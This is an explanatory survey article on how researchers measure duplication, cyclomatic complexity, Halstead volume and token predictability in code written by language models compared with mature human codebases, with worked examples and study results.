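# Redundancy, Repetition and Complexity in Machine-Generated Code Compared with Mature Human Codebases

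## Kinds of redundancy and how repetitive human code is

Code is redundant if it repeats other code, if the program would run the same without it, or if a reader could have guessed it. Programs have always contained some redundancy, but it became a busy research topic when language models began to write much of the world's new software. Researchers now compare model-written code with human code in length, branching, vocabulary and duplication, and their results seem to conflict. Single functions written by older models are shorter and simpler than human ones, while programs and patches from newer systems are more repetitive. Some of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which human code they chose for comparison.

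A *function* is a named piece of a program that takes some inputs, does a job and usually returns a result. A *repository* holds the files of one software project and the history of their changes. A *patch* is one such change, written as a list of lines to add and remove. On GitHub, the best-known site for hosting repositories, contributors usually submit a patch as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review before accepting it. A *mature codebase* is a repository that people have maintained and revised over years.

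*Machine-generated code* is code written by a language model. The model may work alone, answering one request with one piece of code, or inside a *coding agent*, which reads files, runs commands and edits a codebase over many steps. A person normally asked for the code and may have edited it afterwards, so machine and human authorship are not fully separate.

### Duplicated, unneeded and predictable code

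This short Python program adds up a list of prices and a list of weights:

```python
def sum_prices(prices):
    total = 0
    count = len(prices)
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        total = total + prices[i]
    return total

def sum_weights(weights):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(weights)):
        total = total + weights[i]
    return total
```

The two functions do the same work on different lists, which makes them *duplicated code*. They also duplicate Python's built-in `sum` function, and calling `sum` instead would be *reuse*.

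The line `count = len(prices)` is *unneeded code*. Nothing reads `count`, and the program behaves the same if someone deletes the line.

The loop header is *predictable code*. Programming tools split source text into *tokens*, the smallest units they count, such as a name, a number or a bracket. After the tokens `for i in range(len(`, a Python programmer would guess that the name of the list comes next, followed by two closing brackets and a colon, and would nearly always be right.

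Each kind can occur without the others. If the `count` line were deleted, the duplication would remain, but both functions would still be needed if other parts of the program call them. When two files contain the same table of 256 arbitrary-looking constants, the table is duplicated but can't be predicted from the lines above it. A forgotten setting such as `threshold = 0.0837`, which nothing reads, is unneeded, but it occurs only once and is hard to predict. The loop header is predictable in almost every Python program that contains one, but removing it would break the program. A count of one kind is therefore poor evidence about the other two, even when two papers both call what they count "redundancy".

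### The four types of clone

Researchers call two matching pieces of code *clones*, whether or not anybody copied anything. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, set out the four types on which the field agrees. Take three lines that count the prices above a limit:

```python
for p in prices:
    if p > limit:
        count += 1
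```

A *type 1* clone has identical text once spacing, layout and comments are out of the way:

```python
for p in prices:
    if p > limit:    # too expensive
        count += 1
```

In a *type 2* clone the structure is the same, but the literal values or the *identifiers* (the names an author chooses for variables, functions and classes) may differ:

```python
for w in weights:
    if w > maximum:
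        heavy += 1
```

A *type 3* clone has statements added, removed or changed. Here the condition has gained a second part:

```python
for p in prices:
    if p > limit and p < cap:
        count += 1
```

A *type 4* clone does the same thing in different text:

```python
above = filter(lambda p: p > limit, prices)
found = list(above)
count += len(found)
```

By this scheme `sum_prices` and `sum_weights` form a type 3 pair, and they become type 2 once the stray `count` line goes.

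Types 1 and 2 have precise definitions. A tool can find them by splitting the code into tokens, replacing every name and value with a placeholder and looking for identical sequences. This method can also match functions that have the same structure but call different things and serve unrelated purposes. Researchers disagree about how much of a copy can change before it stops being a type 3 clone. For type 4, they disagree about what counts as the same behaviour, such as whether a bubble sort and a merge sort are clones. Svajlenko and Roy found at least 184 clone detection tools and techniques in the literature, and very few of them looked for type 4 clones.

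Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expect language models to produce mainly type 4 clones, reasoning that a model writes the logic from scratch where a person would often paste it. Their method assumes this, but they do not test it. If they are right, most older detectors would miss much of the duplication in machine-generated code.

The minimum match size also affects what a tool reports. Very short matches are usually accidental, so tools typically ignore anything below 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens. A tool with those settings would report none of the three-line examples above.

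### Counting paths

Duplication describes how pieces of code relate to each other. *Cyclomatic complexity*, which T. J. McCabe introduced in 1976, describes the branching inside one function: it is the number of independent paths through it. Consider a ticket price:

```python
def fee(age, member):
    price = 10
    if age < 18:
        price = 5
    if member:
        price = price - 1
    return price
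```

There are four routes from top to bottom. An adult pays 10, a child 5, an adult member 9 and a child member 4. Only three of these routes are independent, so the complexity is 3. If we draw the function as boxes joined by arrows and count how often each route uses each arrow, the counts for the child member equal those for the child plus those for the adult member, minus those for the plain adult. McCabe's formula gives the same answer from the drawing. It takes arrows minus boxes plus two, which is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. In practice, people take a shortcut and add one to the number of decision points, which here are the two `if` statements.

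A common rule of thumb treats scores above 10 as high. A 200-line function with no branches scores only 1, because length barely affects the score. Duplication can also leave the average score unchanged. If a programmer pastes a second copy of `fee` into the project, the two functions still average 3, although there is twice as much code to maintain.

### Four ways to compare the authors

In the simplest design, researchers give a model the description of a function that a person wrote and ask it to write the function again. The person and the model have nearly the same task, so a difference in length or branching probably comes from the author, though the description may omit special cases that the human version handles. The model also isn't given the surrounding project, so the design cannot show whether it would have called existing code.

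Studying reuse requires patches to real projects. Huang and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people in Python repositories, using 3,858 of them for ordinary measures of size and complexity. They measured redundancy in only 617 pull requests, all from the crewAI repository, because it took a lot of computation. They scored each patch by the highest similarity between any function it added and any function already in the repository, excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed. Agents and people worked with the same existing code in this comparison, but they may not have been given the same tasks. If maintainers give agents routine additions and keep delicate repairs for themselves, the difference in tasks will itself make the patches differ.

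*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend their own code as the requirements changed, over 196 stages in 36 problems, and compared the results with the histories of 473 open-source Python repositories. This design is good for measuring whether, and how fast, code gets worse as an agent keeps building on its own early decisions, which a single patch can't show. Differences in absolute level between the agents' code and the repositories are harder to interpret, because the agents' programs are young, small and written to a benchmark's specification, while the repositories are none of these.

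The remaining design measures projects before and after their developers adopt AI tools. It captures ordinary practice, in which people prompt a model, edit its answer and discard some of it. However, researchers usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a given line. A team may also adopt a tool while hiring people or starting a new product, so researchers need to compare it with similar projects that did not adopt the tool to estimate what would have happened without it.

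All four designs need a human side to the comparison, and human code turns out to be very repetitive.

### How much human code repeats

In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (2010), Gabel and Su asked how much of a program its author could have assembled from existing code. They imagined an engineer who can only copy and paste, but can see all the code ever written. To approximate all that code, they used 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 open-source projects, most of them Fedora Linux packages.

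Gabel and Su measured redundancy by sliding a fixed-length window over a project's tokens and looking for matches elsewhere in the collection. Suppose the window is eight tokens long and the project contains the eleven-token line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))`. If the collection also contains `while (path[dlen] == '/') ++dlen;`, the eight tokens from the inner opening bracket to its partner match, so the line is 8/11 redundant. Gabel and Su computed this share for whole projects, once with exact matching and once after renaming identifiers consistently, so that `path[dlen]` and `name[size]` count as the same. They ignored the import lines at the top of files and excluded matches between duplicate files or files with the same name, because they wanted to measure unintended similarity.

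The table gives the percentage of code that is redundant in the median project. Each cell lists the figure for exact matches, then the figure after renaming. The line counts assume about seven tokens per line, which is close to the average in the collection.

| Window | Roughly | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 line | 63.3 / 98.3 | 54.5 / 97.9 | 69.5 / 98.2 |
| 20 tokens | 3 lines | 7.8 / 59.5 | 3.2 / 48.1 | 9.6 / 72.2 |
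| 35 tokens | 5 lines | 4.1 / 14.8 | 0.9 / 9.8 | 3.9 / 23.0 |
| 77 tokens | 11 lines | 2.0 / 4.5 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 4.9 |
| 120 tokens | 17 lines | 1.4 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 1.3 / 2.6 |

If names are ignored, a single line of code is almost never new. At three lines, about half or more of a project still has a precedent, but by eleven lines nearly all of it is unique. The wide gap between the two numbers at 20 tokens suggests that programmers repeatedly write the same short structures independently, using their own names. The gap closes in the longest windows, where Gabel and Su think most of the remaining matches are deliberate copies.

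If half of the three-line fragments in a model's code already exist elsewhere, that does not by itself show that the code is more repetitive than human code, because the same was true of human C code in 2010. This repetitiveness led other researchers to the naturalness hypothesis, the idea that code is regular enough for a statistical model to predict.

In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) counted duplicate whole files in 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding *forks*, the copies of a project that GitHub itself records as copies. The projects held 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. Only 85 million of these were distinct, so about 80% were exact copies of other files in the collection.

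*Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, by one of the co-authors, Máj (2023), breaks that number down by language: 60% of Java files were distinct, compared with 29% for Python, 27% for C++ and 6% for JavaScript. About three fifths of all the files were JavaScript, and without them the share of copies drops to about 58%. The JavaScript figure is so low mainly because some developers upload their `node_modules` folder, into which the package manager npm downloads the libraries a project depends on, along with their own work. These folders held 70% of the JavaScript files, but 89% of the remaining files were also duplicated. When the researchers classified a sample by hand, they traced most exact copies to libraries that people had included in their projects.

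The GitHub count mostly reflects people storing other people's code, so it is little help in measuring how often programmers repeat themselves. An agent that writes its own version of an existing helper function is repeating code from the project it works in, so the clone rate within a single system is a better measure of that. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, report from several studies that duplicated code can make up about 5% to 20% of a system. Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful*, cite a suspected 10% to 15% for many large systems and more than 50% for one COBOL system.

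These rates depend heavily on how people measure them. Kapser and Godfrey ran one detector twice on the Apache web server. It reported 10,657 groups of matching regions with a minimum clone length of 30 tokens, and 1,580 with a minimum of 60. They checked 100 random groups from each run and rejected 41 as false alarms at 30 tokens and 7 at 60. For the spreadsheet program Gnumeric, they rejected 69% at 30 tokens and 29% at 60.

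Roy and Cordy (2009), in *Near-miss function clones in open source software*, used a stricter method, comparing only whole functions of three lines or more. They studied 23 systems, ranging from a 4,000-line program to the Linux kernel with 6.3 million lines, and set four limits on how much two functions could differ, from no difference to 30% of the lines. They checked every reported clone by hand and found no false alarms when the limit was 20% or less. But a clone rate for functions that differ by at most 20% can't be compared directly with a rate based on any run of 30 matching tokens, so a clone rate for machine-generated code is meaningful only when compared with a rate for human code from the same tool with the same settings.

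### Copying on purpose

Kapser and Godfrey argue that clones are not necessarily a fault, because removing them has drawbacks. They accept the usual objection that a bug in copied code exists in every copy, and someone has to find them all. But to remove a clone, a programmer must write one general version that serves every caller, and that version can be harder to understand than two plain copies. It also ties its callers together, so a change for one may break another.

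Their clearest case is the Linux kernel's drivers, which operate particular pieces of hardware. Developers copied the file `NCR5380.c` to `atari_NCR5380.c` and adapted it for Atari machines, then copied the result to `sun3_NCR5380.c` for the Sun 3. Merging the three would mean testing every change on old machines that few people still own. The developers also recorded which file each copy came from, so a later maintainer who finds a bug can trace it through the copies. Banks copy code for a similar reason, because a mistake in shared code can cost them far more than the extra maintenance.

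To see how often cloning has a good reason, Kapser and Godfrey sampled clones from Apache and Gnumeric, each a little over 300,000 lines, and judged whether each clone helped or harmed maintenance. With a minimum clone length of 30 tokens, they rated 71% of the sampled Apache clones and 33% of the Gnumeric clones as good. With a 60-token minimum, the figures were 42% and 57%. Some of the good clones in Gnumeric were statistical functions whose variable names followed mathematical notation, which a merged version would have lost. The harmful clones included an Apache memory-allocation routine repeated in many places without a safety check.

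The percentages are uncertain because one of the two authors made all the judgements without a second person checking them, and each sample held fewer than a hundred groups once false positives were removed. The ratings also move in opposite directions in the two programs as the minimum clone length rises, so they establish no general rule about long and short clones. They do support the more modest claim that a fair amount of the duplication in well-maintained software has a defensible reason. Godfrey and Kapser (2021), in *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, repeat the argument and advise developers to consider the intent behind a clone, its likely risk and the plans for managing it before they remove it.

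Coding agents might differ from the Linux developers in whether they duplicate code deliberately, which a clone detector does not measure. An agent may write a second date parser because it never opened the file containing the first. In that case, nobody weighed duplicating the parser against reusing it, and no comment points to the original. People also duplicate code by accident, as when a programmer writes a familiar solution from memory without knowing that a colleague has already written it.

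### What "mature" means in practice

Maintenance changes the complexity and duplication of code, whoever wrote the first draft. A function that reads dates may start with a single `if` and, five years later, have added branches for two-digit years, a leap-day bug and one customer's odd file format. Each added branch raises its cyclomatic complexity. Duplication can rise or fall. It falls if someone merges four near-copies of the function, which is a form of *refactoring*, or restructuring code without changing what it does. It rises if the project gains clones with age, as the Linux drivers did. A study that compares new machine-generated code with ten-year-old human code is therefore comparing code that differs in age as well as authorship.

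Researchers also define "mature" in ways that have little to do with age. Huang and colleagues use the word for repositories with more than 500 *stars*, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Stars measure attention, so a popular project can collect thousands in its first year.

Máj and his colleagues showed how much the rule for choosing projects can affect a study's results. They reused the statistical model from an earlier study, which had linked 17 programming languages to the number of bugs in popular projects, and changed only this rule. They found a statistically significant link for 7 of the languages when they chose the most-starred projects, and for 14 when they chose the projects whose changes had touched the most files. The links in the second group often ran in the opposite direction from those found under the other rules they tried. The starred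 projects also included many smaller ones. A random sample from GitHub would be no better, because most repositories are tiny, abandoned or hold student exercises.

Another weakness of recent baselines is that a model may have written some of their "human" code. Orlanski and colleagues make a separate comparison with changes from before 2024. The 2010 and 2017 studies used code old enough to avoid this problem, but not all of it was written by hand. In one text editor that Gabel and Su examined, files produced by an older kind of code generator made up more than half of the code.

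## Size and branching of single functions

Older language models asked to rewrite a human function from its description usually produce a much shorter version with fewer branches. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) measured this on 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had already found that the models' Python and Java functions were 6.75 lines shorter on average, and the 2026 study added C and more measures of complexity. Studies with other tasks and other human references have found that some models write code with more branches than people do.

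### How the rewriting study worked

The human functions came from about 34,000 GitHub repositories: 285,249 in Python, 221,795 in Java and 280,518 in C. Each had a *docstring*, a short description written by the programmer alongside the code. Improta and colleagues gave a model the docstring and the function's *signature*, the line that states its name and parameters. The model had to write the rest without access to any other file from the project.

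Three models generated code for each function. DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) covered Python, Java and C. The third model was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for Python and Java, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for C. The gpt-3.5-turbo code came from an existing dataset called HMCorp. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers limited each output they generated themselves to 512 tokens, which are often parts of words.

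The study did not test whether any of the answers worked, because code taken from so many projects rarely has tests that can run on a single function. It relied on the models' published benchmark scores as evidence that they usually write working code. A function may therefore look short and simple because it does only part of the job.

### Halstead volume

Besides lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, the study used *Halstead volume*, a size measure that also partly reflects variety. To calculate it, we divide the code into operators (keywords, punctuation and symbols such as `+`) and operands (names and literal values). The volume is the total number of operators and operands, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones.

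The line `total = total + price` has two operators, `=` and `+`, and three operands, `total`, `total` and `price`. That makes five symbols, four of them distinct, so the Halstead volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. Writing the same line twice doubles the number of symbols to ten but adds no distinct ones, so the volume is 20. If the second line is `mass = mass + weight` instead, there are six distinct symbols and the volume is about 26. Repeating old names therefore adds less volume than introducing new ones, but length affects volume far more than variety does.

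### Half the length and half the decisions

The table gives the mean for each measure, with the standard deviation in brackets. The model rows are averages over the three models.

| | Lines of code | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, human | 12.76 (15.37) | 4.02 (4.61) | 611 (1,019) |
| Python, models | 6.56 (5.14) | 2.47 (2.01) | 274 (299) |
| Java, human | 14.09 (18.61) | 3.68 (5.74) | 602 (1,178) |
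| Java, models | 7.80 (5.84) | 2.22 (1.91) | 297 (293) |
| C, human | 26.41 (25.43) | 5.97 (6.90) | 1,030 (1,181) |
| C, models | 11.36 (7.56) | 3.29 (2.45) | 400 (326) |

The models' functions have a little over half as many lines as the human ones in Python and Java, and 43% as many in C. Cyclomatic complexity seems to differ less, at 55% to 61% of the human figure, partly because every function scores at least 1. Subtracting that 1 leaves the number of decision points, and the human functions have slightly more than twice as many: 3.02 against 1.47 in Python, 2.68 against 1.22 in Java and 4.97 against 2.29 in C. So branching is lower by roughly the same proportion as length. The Maintainability Index gives small functions higher scores by construction, and therefore ranks the models' code above the human code.

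The models' functions also vary less in length. The standard deviation of line counts is about three times as large for human functions as for the models' functions. In Python and Java, the human standard deviation is larger than the human mean, which can only happen if a minority of very long functions pulls the mean up. A typical human function is therefore shorter than the mean, and the gap between typical human and model functions is probably smaller than the gap between the averages.

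The average over three models hides large differences between them. Each cell below gives mean lines, then mean cyclomatic complexity.

| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.76 / 4.02 | 14.09 / 3.68 | 26.41 / 5.97 |
| OpenAI model | 6.80 / 2.52 | 8.95 / 2.51 | 14.51 / 4.68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.66 / 2.18 | 7.61 / 2.06 | 7.05 / 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.23 / 2.71 | 6.84 / 2.10 | 12.51 / 3.21 |

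In C, gpt-oss-20B wrote functions twice as long as DeepSeek-Coder's for the same descriptions. That 7.5-line difference is larger than the difference in Python between human-written functions and the average model's. Improta and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 of the Python descriptions and 1,000 of the Java ones, and it wrote longer functions than gpt-3.5-turbo in both languages.

### What the missing lines might contain

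Improta and colleagues think that the models leave out error handling, edge cases, configuration and the checking of parameters. This is plausible, but they did not examine what the extra human lines do, and other causes could produce the same averages. Suppose the docstring is "Read a settings file and return its contents." A model might write:

```python
def load_settings(path, strict=False):
    with open(path) as f:
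        return json.load(f)
```

The version in the repository might look like this:

```python
def load_settings(path, strict=False):
    if not os.path.exists(path):
        return DEFAULTS
    with open(path) as f:
        settings = json.load(f)
    if "colour" in settings:    # files from before version 2
        settings["color"] = settings.pop("colour")
    if strict:
        check_names(settings)
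    return settings
```

The human version has ten lines and a complexity of 4, compared with three lines and a complexity of 1 for the model's version. A careful programmer would think of the missing file without being told to, so a model that ignores this case has made the kind of omission the researchers have in mind. But nobody could guess from the docstring that old files use the spelling `colour`, and a model would have to see the rest of the project to know that `DEFAULTS` and `check_names` exist.

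There is some evidence that the older models omitted checks. An automatic checker found 17,010 places where DeepSeek-Coder's C code ignored a return value that could signal an error. In total, DeepSeek-Coder had 22,698 faults related to checking in C, compared with between 4,360 and 7,583 for each of the other two models and for the human programmers. This supports the explanation for DeepSeek-Coder but not for the other two models. All three models also left more parameters unused in C than people did, which suggests that some of their functions did less than their signatures allowed for.

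*What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examines why GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and four smaller open models gave wrong answers to programming exercises. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 small Python exercises with thorough tests, missing checks for corner cases made up 54.4% of the errors classed as misunderstandings or faulty logic. Errors of this class occurred in about a quarter of all answers, so roughly one answer in seven lacked a check that it needed. Models of that generation clearly overlooked edge cases, but these figures don't show whether the code to handle them would fill half of a function.

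The prompt may explain much of the rest. The docstrings averaged about 26 tokens in Python, 25 in Java and 39 in C. Descriptions in HumanEval+ average 131 tokens, for solutions that average 11.3 lines, so those models had about five times as much description as the Python docstrings provided for a function of similar length. gpt-3.5-turbo may also have had less information than the other models. Its prompts in HMCorp were the docstrings, and its Python functions average 1.66 parameters, compared with 2.32 in the originals. A model that follows a given signature keeps all the parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably often worked without a signature.

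The effect of missing project context is harder to assess because it could make functions longer or shorter. A model that had the surrounding files might write a longer function to handle special cases the project needs, or a shorter one that calls an existing helper function for most of the task.

The 512-token limit matters mainly for C. If a line takes around ten tokens, the limit is about 50 lines, and a fair number of the human C functions must be longer than that. A C function cut off at the limit lacks its closing brace and cannot be parsed. Improta and colleagues excluded unparseable functions, which would have removed some of the longest answers from the models' averages. In C, 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers and 13% of DeepSeek-Coder's were empty or unparseable, against 4% of the human functions, though truncation is only one possible reason. Truncation is unlikely to explain most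 of the difference in length between human and model functions, because the average answer was far below the limit, and the Python answers from HMCorp, which the researchers had not generated themselves, were about as short as the others.

Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could run the human and model versions of a function on missing files, empty lists and other awkward inputs. If the model's version fails more often on inputs that any careful programmer would foresee, it has left out something it should have included. People could also label each extra line in the human version as a general safety check, a rule specific to the project or a longer way of doing the same thing. To test the effect of the prompt, researchers could give the same model a description that lists every special case. They could test the effect of context by supplying the surrounding files,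 and the effect of truncation by raising the limit.

### A newer model on harder tasks

Improta and colleagues also tested a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They gave it 200 tasks in each language, and the prompt again contained a description and a signature.

| Claude Opus 4.8, as a share of the human mean | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 98.7% | 94.9% | 78.7% |
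| Halstead volume | 86.3% | 91.9% | 75.5% |

The generated functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. A short description and a lack of project files therefore do not force a model to write short functions. This makes them less likely to fully explain the earlier gap, although they may still have affected the older models, which perhaps added less code beyond what was described.

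We can't tell how much of the change is due to the newer model, because the length constraints and the choice of tasks also changed. The researchers put no limit on the length of Opus's answers, and they took the 600 tasks from a benchmark of difficult cases, for which at least two of the older models had each produced code with three or more warnings about defects or security. Longer code gives an automatic checker more to flag, so this rule probably favoured tasks on which the older models had written more than usual. The researchers compared Opus's functions on these tasks with the human ones, but not with those of the older models.

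Even with these reservations, the test shows that writing half as much as a person was specific to particular older models in a particular setting, not general to machine-generated code. Code of similar length can still differ in content. On the same tasks, 28.0% of Opus's Python functions triggered a security warning, against 15.5% of the human ones. The study gives no cyclomatic complexity for Opus, so whether its functions branch as much as human ones is unknown.

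### Studies in which models branch more

Dou and colleagues found that the models' solutions to HumanEval+ typically had fewer lines than the human-written reference solutions but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity. They compared only model solutions that passed all the tests. The reference solutions have an average complexity of 3.1. Claude 3 was an exception, as its solutions were less complex as well as shorter. It called more library functions, and the researchers think these calls replaced some of the more complicated code.

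Since every answer in this comparison passed the tests, the models did not save lines by leaving out tested behaviour. This suggests that models of that period wrote somewhat more compactly than the people who wrote the reference solutions. The difference in complexity was small, and the comparison covered only short exercises in one language.

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap. The study used problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website where people submit whole programs for testing. The human solutions dated from before 2020 and had all passed the site's tests. The study selected 200 problems in four bands of difficulty and had 11 models write 32 solutions to each. It averaged the scores for each problem first, then across all problems.

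In Python, the human solutions had a mean cyclomatic complexity of 2.64. Every model scored higher, from 4.16 for DeepSeek-V3 to 11.64 for Gemma 3 27B. In C and C++, counted as one language, the human mean was 12.62, and ten of the 11 models scored lower, from 8.01 for GPT-4o mini to 12.13 for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma again had the highest mean, at 18.64.

The human Python programs averaged 36.0 source lines, more than those of any of the 11 models. But they averaged 23.6 *logical lines* (roughly, individual statements), fewer than those of nine models.

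### Adding or averaging complexity

A contest program can contain several functions, so its complexity score depends on how the functions' scores are combined. A program with nine decision points in one function has a complexity of 10. Splitting the same decision points equally among three functions gives each a score of 4, so the sum is 12 and the average is 4. Averaging therefore makes a programmer who divides a program into small functions appear to branch much less than one who doesn't.

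Xu and colleagues give the general form of McCabe's formula, which adds twice the number of separate diagrams instead of just two. For a whole program with one diagram per function, the result is the sum of the functions' complexities. They do not say whether they applied the formula this way or how they treated code outside any function.

Code outside functions could greatly affect these scores. The human scores are nearly five times as high in C and C++ as in Python, although the problems come from the same set of 200. Python's compactness seems too small a factor to explain such a difference. People often write a short Python solution as a plain script with no functions, while in C and C++ nearly all of the working code must be inside a function. A tool that scores only functions would miss the branches in a human script but count the same branches if a model had put them in a function.

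This is a guess, but it fits another of their results. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues had six models solve problems either from the description alone or by revising an accepted human solution. The human Python programs had a mean complexity of 2.53. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 7.56 from the description alone and 2.92 when revising human code, and Gemma averaged 7.94 and 2.91. A model that revises a script will often leave it as a script, so its branches would again go uncounted. The models may also have kept the simpler human logic. In either case, the same model can appear to write simple or complicated Python depending on what the prompt contains.

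Improta and colleagues calculated their metrics for each function, so a model that divides its answer among several small functions scores lower than it would for the same code in a single function. This may have contributed to the low figures for DeepSeek-Coder, which often wrapped its Python answers in small classes.

### Why the results disagree

The human code in the three studies comes from very different sources. Improta and colleagues used functions from working projects, which can gather special cases over years of revision, and the docstrings cover few of these. In the exercises used by Dou and colleagues, the reference solution meets the same description that the model received, so the model has much less to leave out. Both studies tested GPT-3.5. Its code branched less than human code in the first study, while in the second, Dou and colleagues name only Claude 3 as an exception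 to their finding that model code was more complex. The choice of model therefore can't be the whole reason the two studies disagree about branching, and the difference in tasks and human references is a more likely cause.

The choice of model affects complexity. On the same problems, Gemma's C and C++ programs had more than twice the complexity of GPT-4o mini's, with the human mean between them. The effect of programming language is less certain. In the rewriting study, the models' code branched less in all three languages, and the reversal between Python and C/C++ on Codeforces may come partly from how the tool counts.

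The programs in the Codeforces comparison also differed in correctness, because all the human programs had been accepted but some of the model programs had failed. Xu and colleagues checked six models' answers to three problems by hand, and only 7 of the 18 programs written from the problem description alone passed. A wrong program can be simpler than a right one because it ignores a difficult case, or more complicated because the model chose a poor method.

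*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) addresses several of these problems in a benchmark of contest tasks in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. It measures the length and complexity of a model's program only if the program passes all the tests, and compares them with the average of at least three human solutions. It also excludes human solutions whose complexity is more than three standard deviations above the mean for that task, so that one unusually complex program can't distort the average.

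Nogueira and colleagues' score is 0 when the model matches the human average. It rises towards 1 as the model's code gets shorter or simpler, and falls towards −1 as it gets longer or more complex. If people average a complexity of 5 and the model averages 4, the score is 1 − e^(−1/5), or about 0.18. Treating smaller as better is reasonable here because the tests have already rejected programs that leave out any required behaviour the tests cover. The six models they tested solved far fewer of the harder problems, but the gap between the models' correct programs and the human ones did not change as drastically.

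## Vocabulary and predictability of the code

Two functions with the same length and branching can differ in how many distinct names they use. In the rewriting study, the language models used fewer distinct tokens than the human programmers, and the structure of their code was easier to predict. Improta and colleagues take both results as signs of a more templated style. The vocabulary result is weak evidence for this, because the models also wrote about half as much code. The structure result is stronger evidence, although it compares thousands of people with one model at a time.

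### Measuring variety and predictability

Take this line of C:

```c
x = x + 1; y = y + 1;
```

The line has twelve tokens but a *vocabulary size* of 6, the number of distinct tokens: `x`, `y`, `=`, `+`, `1` and `;`. The *type-token ratio* is the vocabulary size divided by the total number of tokens, here 6/12 = 0.5. If a programmer pastes the line a second time, the vocabulary size stays at 6 and the ratio drops to 0.25. Longer texts nearly always have lower ratios because they keep reusing the same tokens, so the ratio gives a fair comparison only between texts of similar length.

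*Cross-entropy* measures how hard the tokens are to guess. Calculating it requires a statistical model that gives a probability to every possible next token. We call this model a *predictor* to distinguish it from the language models that write code. The simplest useful kind is an *n-gram model*, which counts how often each token followed each short run of tokens in some training code. With n = 2, it uses only the previous token. In the line above, `=` follows `x` once and `+` follows it once, so after `x` the predictor gives each a probability of 1/2. After `=`, it gives `x` and `y` 1/2 each. `1` always follows `+`, and the semicolon always follows `1`, so each gets a probability of 1 in that position.

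Now test the predictor on a new line, `x = y + 1;`, starting after the `x`. A token with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a certainty costs nothing. The tokens `=`, `y` and `+` cost one bit each, and `1` and `;` are free. That makes 3 bits for five tokens, or a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits per token. In general:

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

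Here n is the number of tokens in the test code. *Perplexity* is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, in this case about 1.5. We can read it as the number of equally likely tokens the predictor is choosing between. A predictor that ignored context and used only the fact that the six tokens were equally common would need log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits per token, which is a perplexity of 6.

If the new line began a statement with `z`, our predictor would give it a probability of zero, and encoding it would take infinitely many bits. Real predictors avoid this by *smoothing*, which reserves some probability for anything absent from their training data. Unfamiliar names still take many bits to encode, so an author's naming habits can have a large effect on cross-entropy.

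### The naturalness hypothesis

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) proposed the naturalness hypothesis in *On the Naturalness of Software*, arguing that people mostly write simple, repetitive programs even though programming languages allow great variety. To test this, they trained n-gram models on ten Java projects and on two collections of English text, each time holding back a tenth of the text for testing.

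English text had a cross-entropy of about 10 bits per token with no context and a little under 8 with the longest context. Java started lower, levelled off once the predictor used sequences of three or four tokens, and fell below 2 bits in some projects. Predicting a token at 8 bits is as hard as choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, compared with four at 2 bits.

To test whether Java's strict grammar alone explained this result, Hindle and colleagues trained a predictor on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every predictor did worse on the other projects than on its own, although the grammar was the same. The predictors had evidently learned habits and names particular to their own projects.

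Later researchers disagreed about how much more repetitive code is than English once grammar is taken out. *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?* (2019) attributes most of the difference to fixed syntax such as semicolons and braces, and finds code only slightly more repetitive than technical English without them. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, allowed for grammar in several ways and still found Java significantly more repetitive than English. They separate a *closed vocabulary* of keywords, operators and punctuation, which stays the same size however much code people write, from an *open vocabulary* of names, which keeps growing. Comparing the same samples of human and machine-written code can therefore give different results depending on whether punctuation or names dominate the measure.

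### Fewer distinct tokens in half as much code

Improta and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in all the code by each author, treating the human programmers together as a single author. In Python, the human code had 70,542 and the three models averaged 62,060, or 88% of the human count. The models' average was also 88% of the human count in Java (50,325 against 57,356) and 85% in C (51,388 against 60,120). Improta and colleagues conclude that the models reuse their vocabulary more.

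Vocabulary size depends on the amount of text, which makes the comparison difficult. The relationship usually follows *Heaps' law*, V = K × N^β, where V is the vocabulary size, N the total number of tokens, K a constant and β a growth exponent below 1. If β is 0.5, a text half as long has about 71% of the vocabulary. The models' 88% would match human code cut to half its length if β were about 0.18. With a higher exponent, the models' code would have more distinct tokens than the shortened human code, and so would be more varied for its length.

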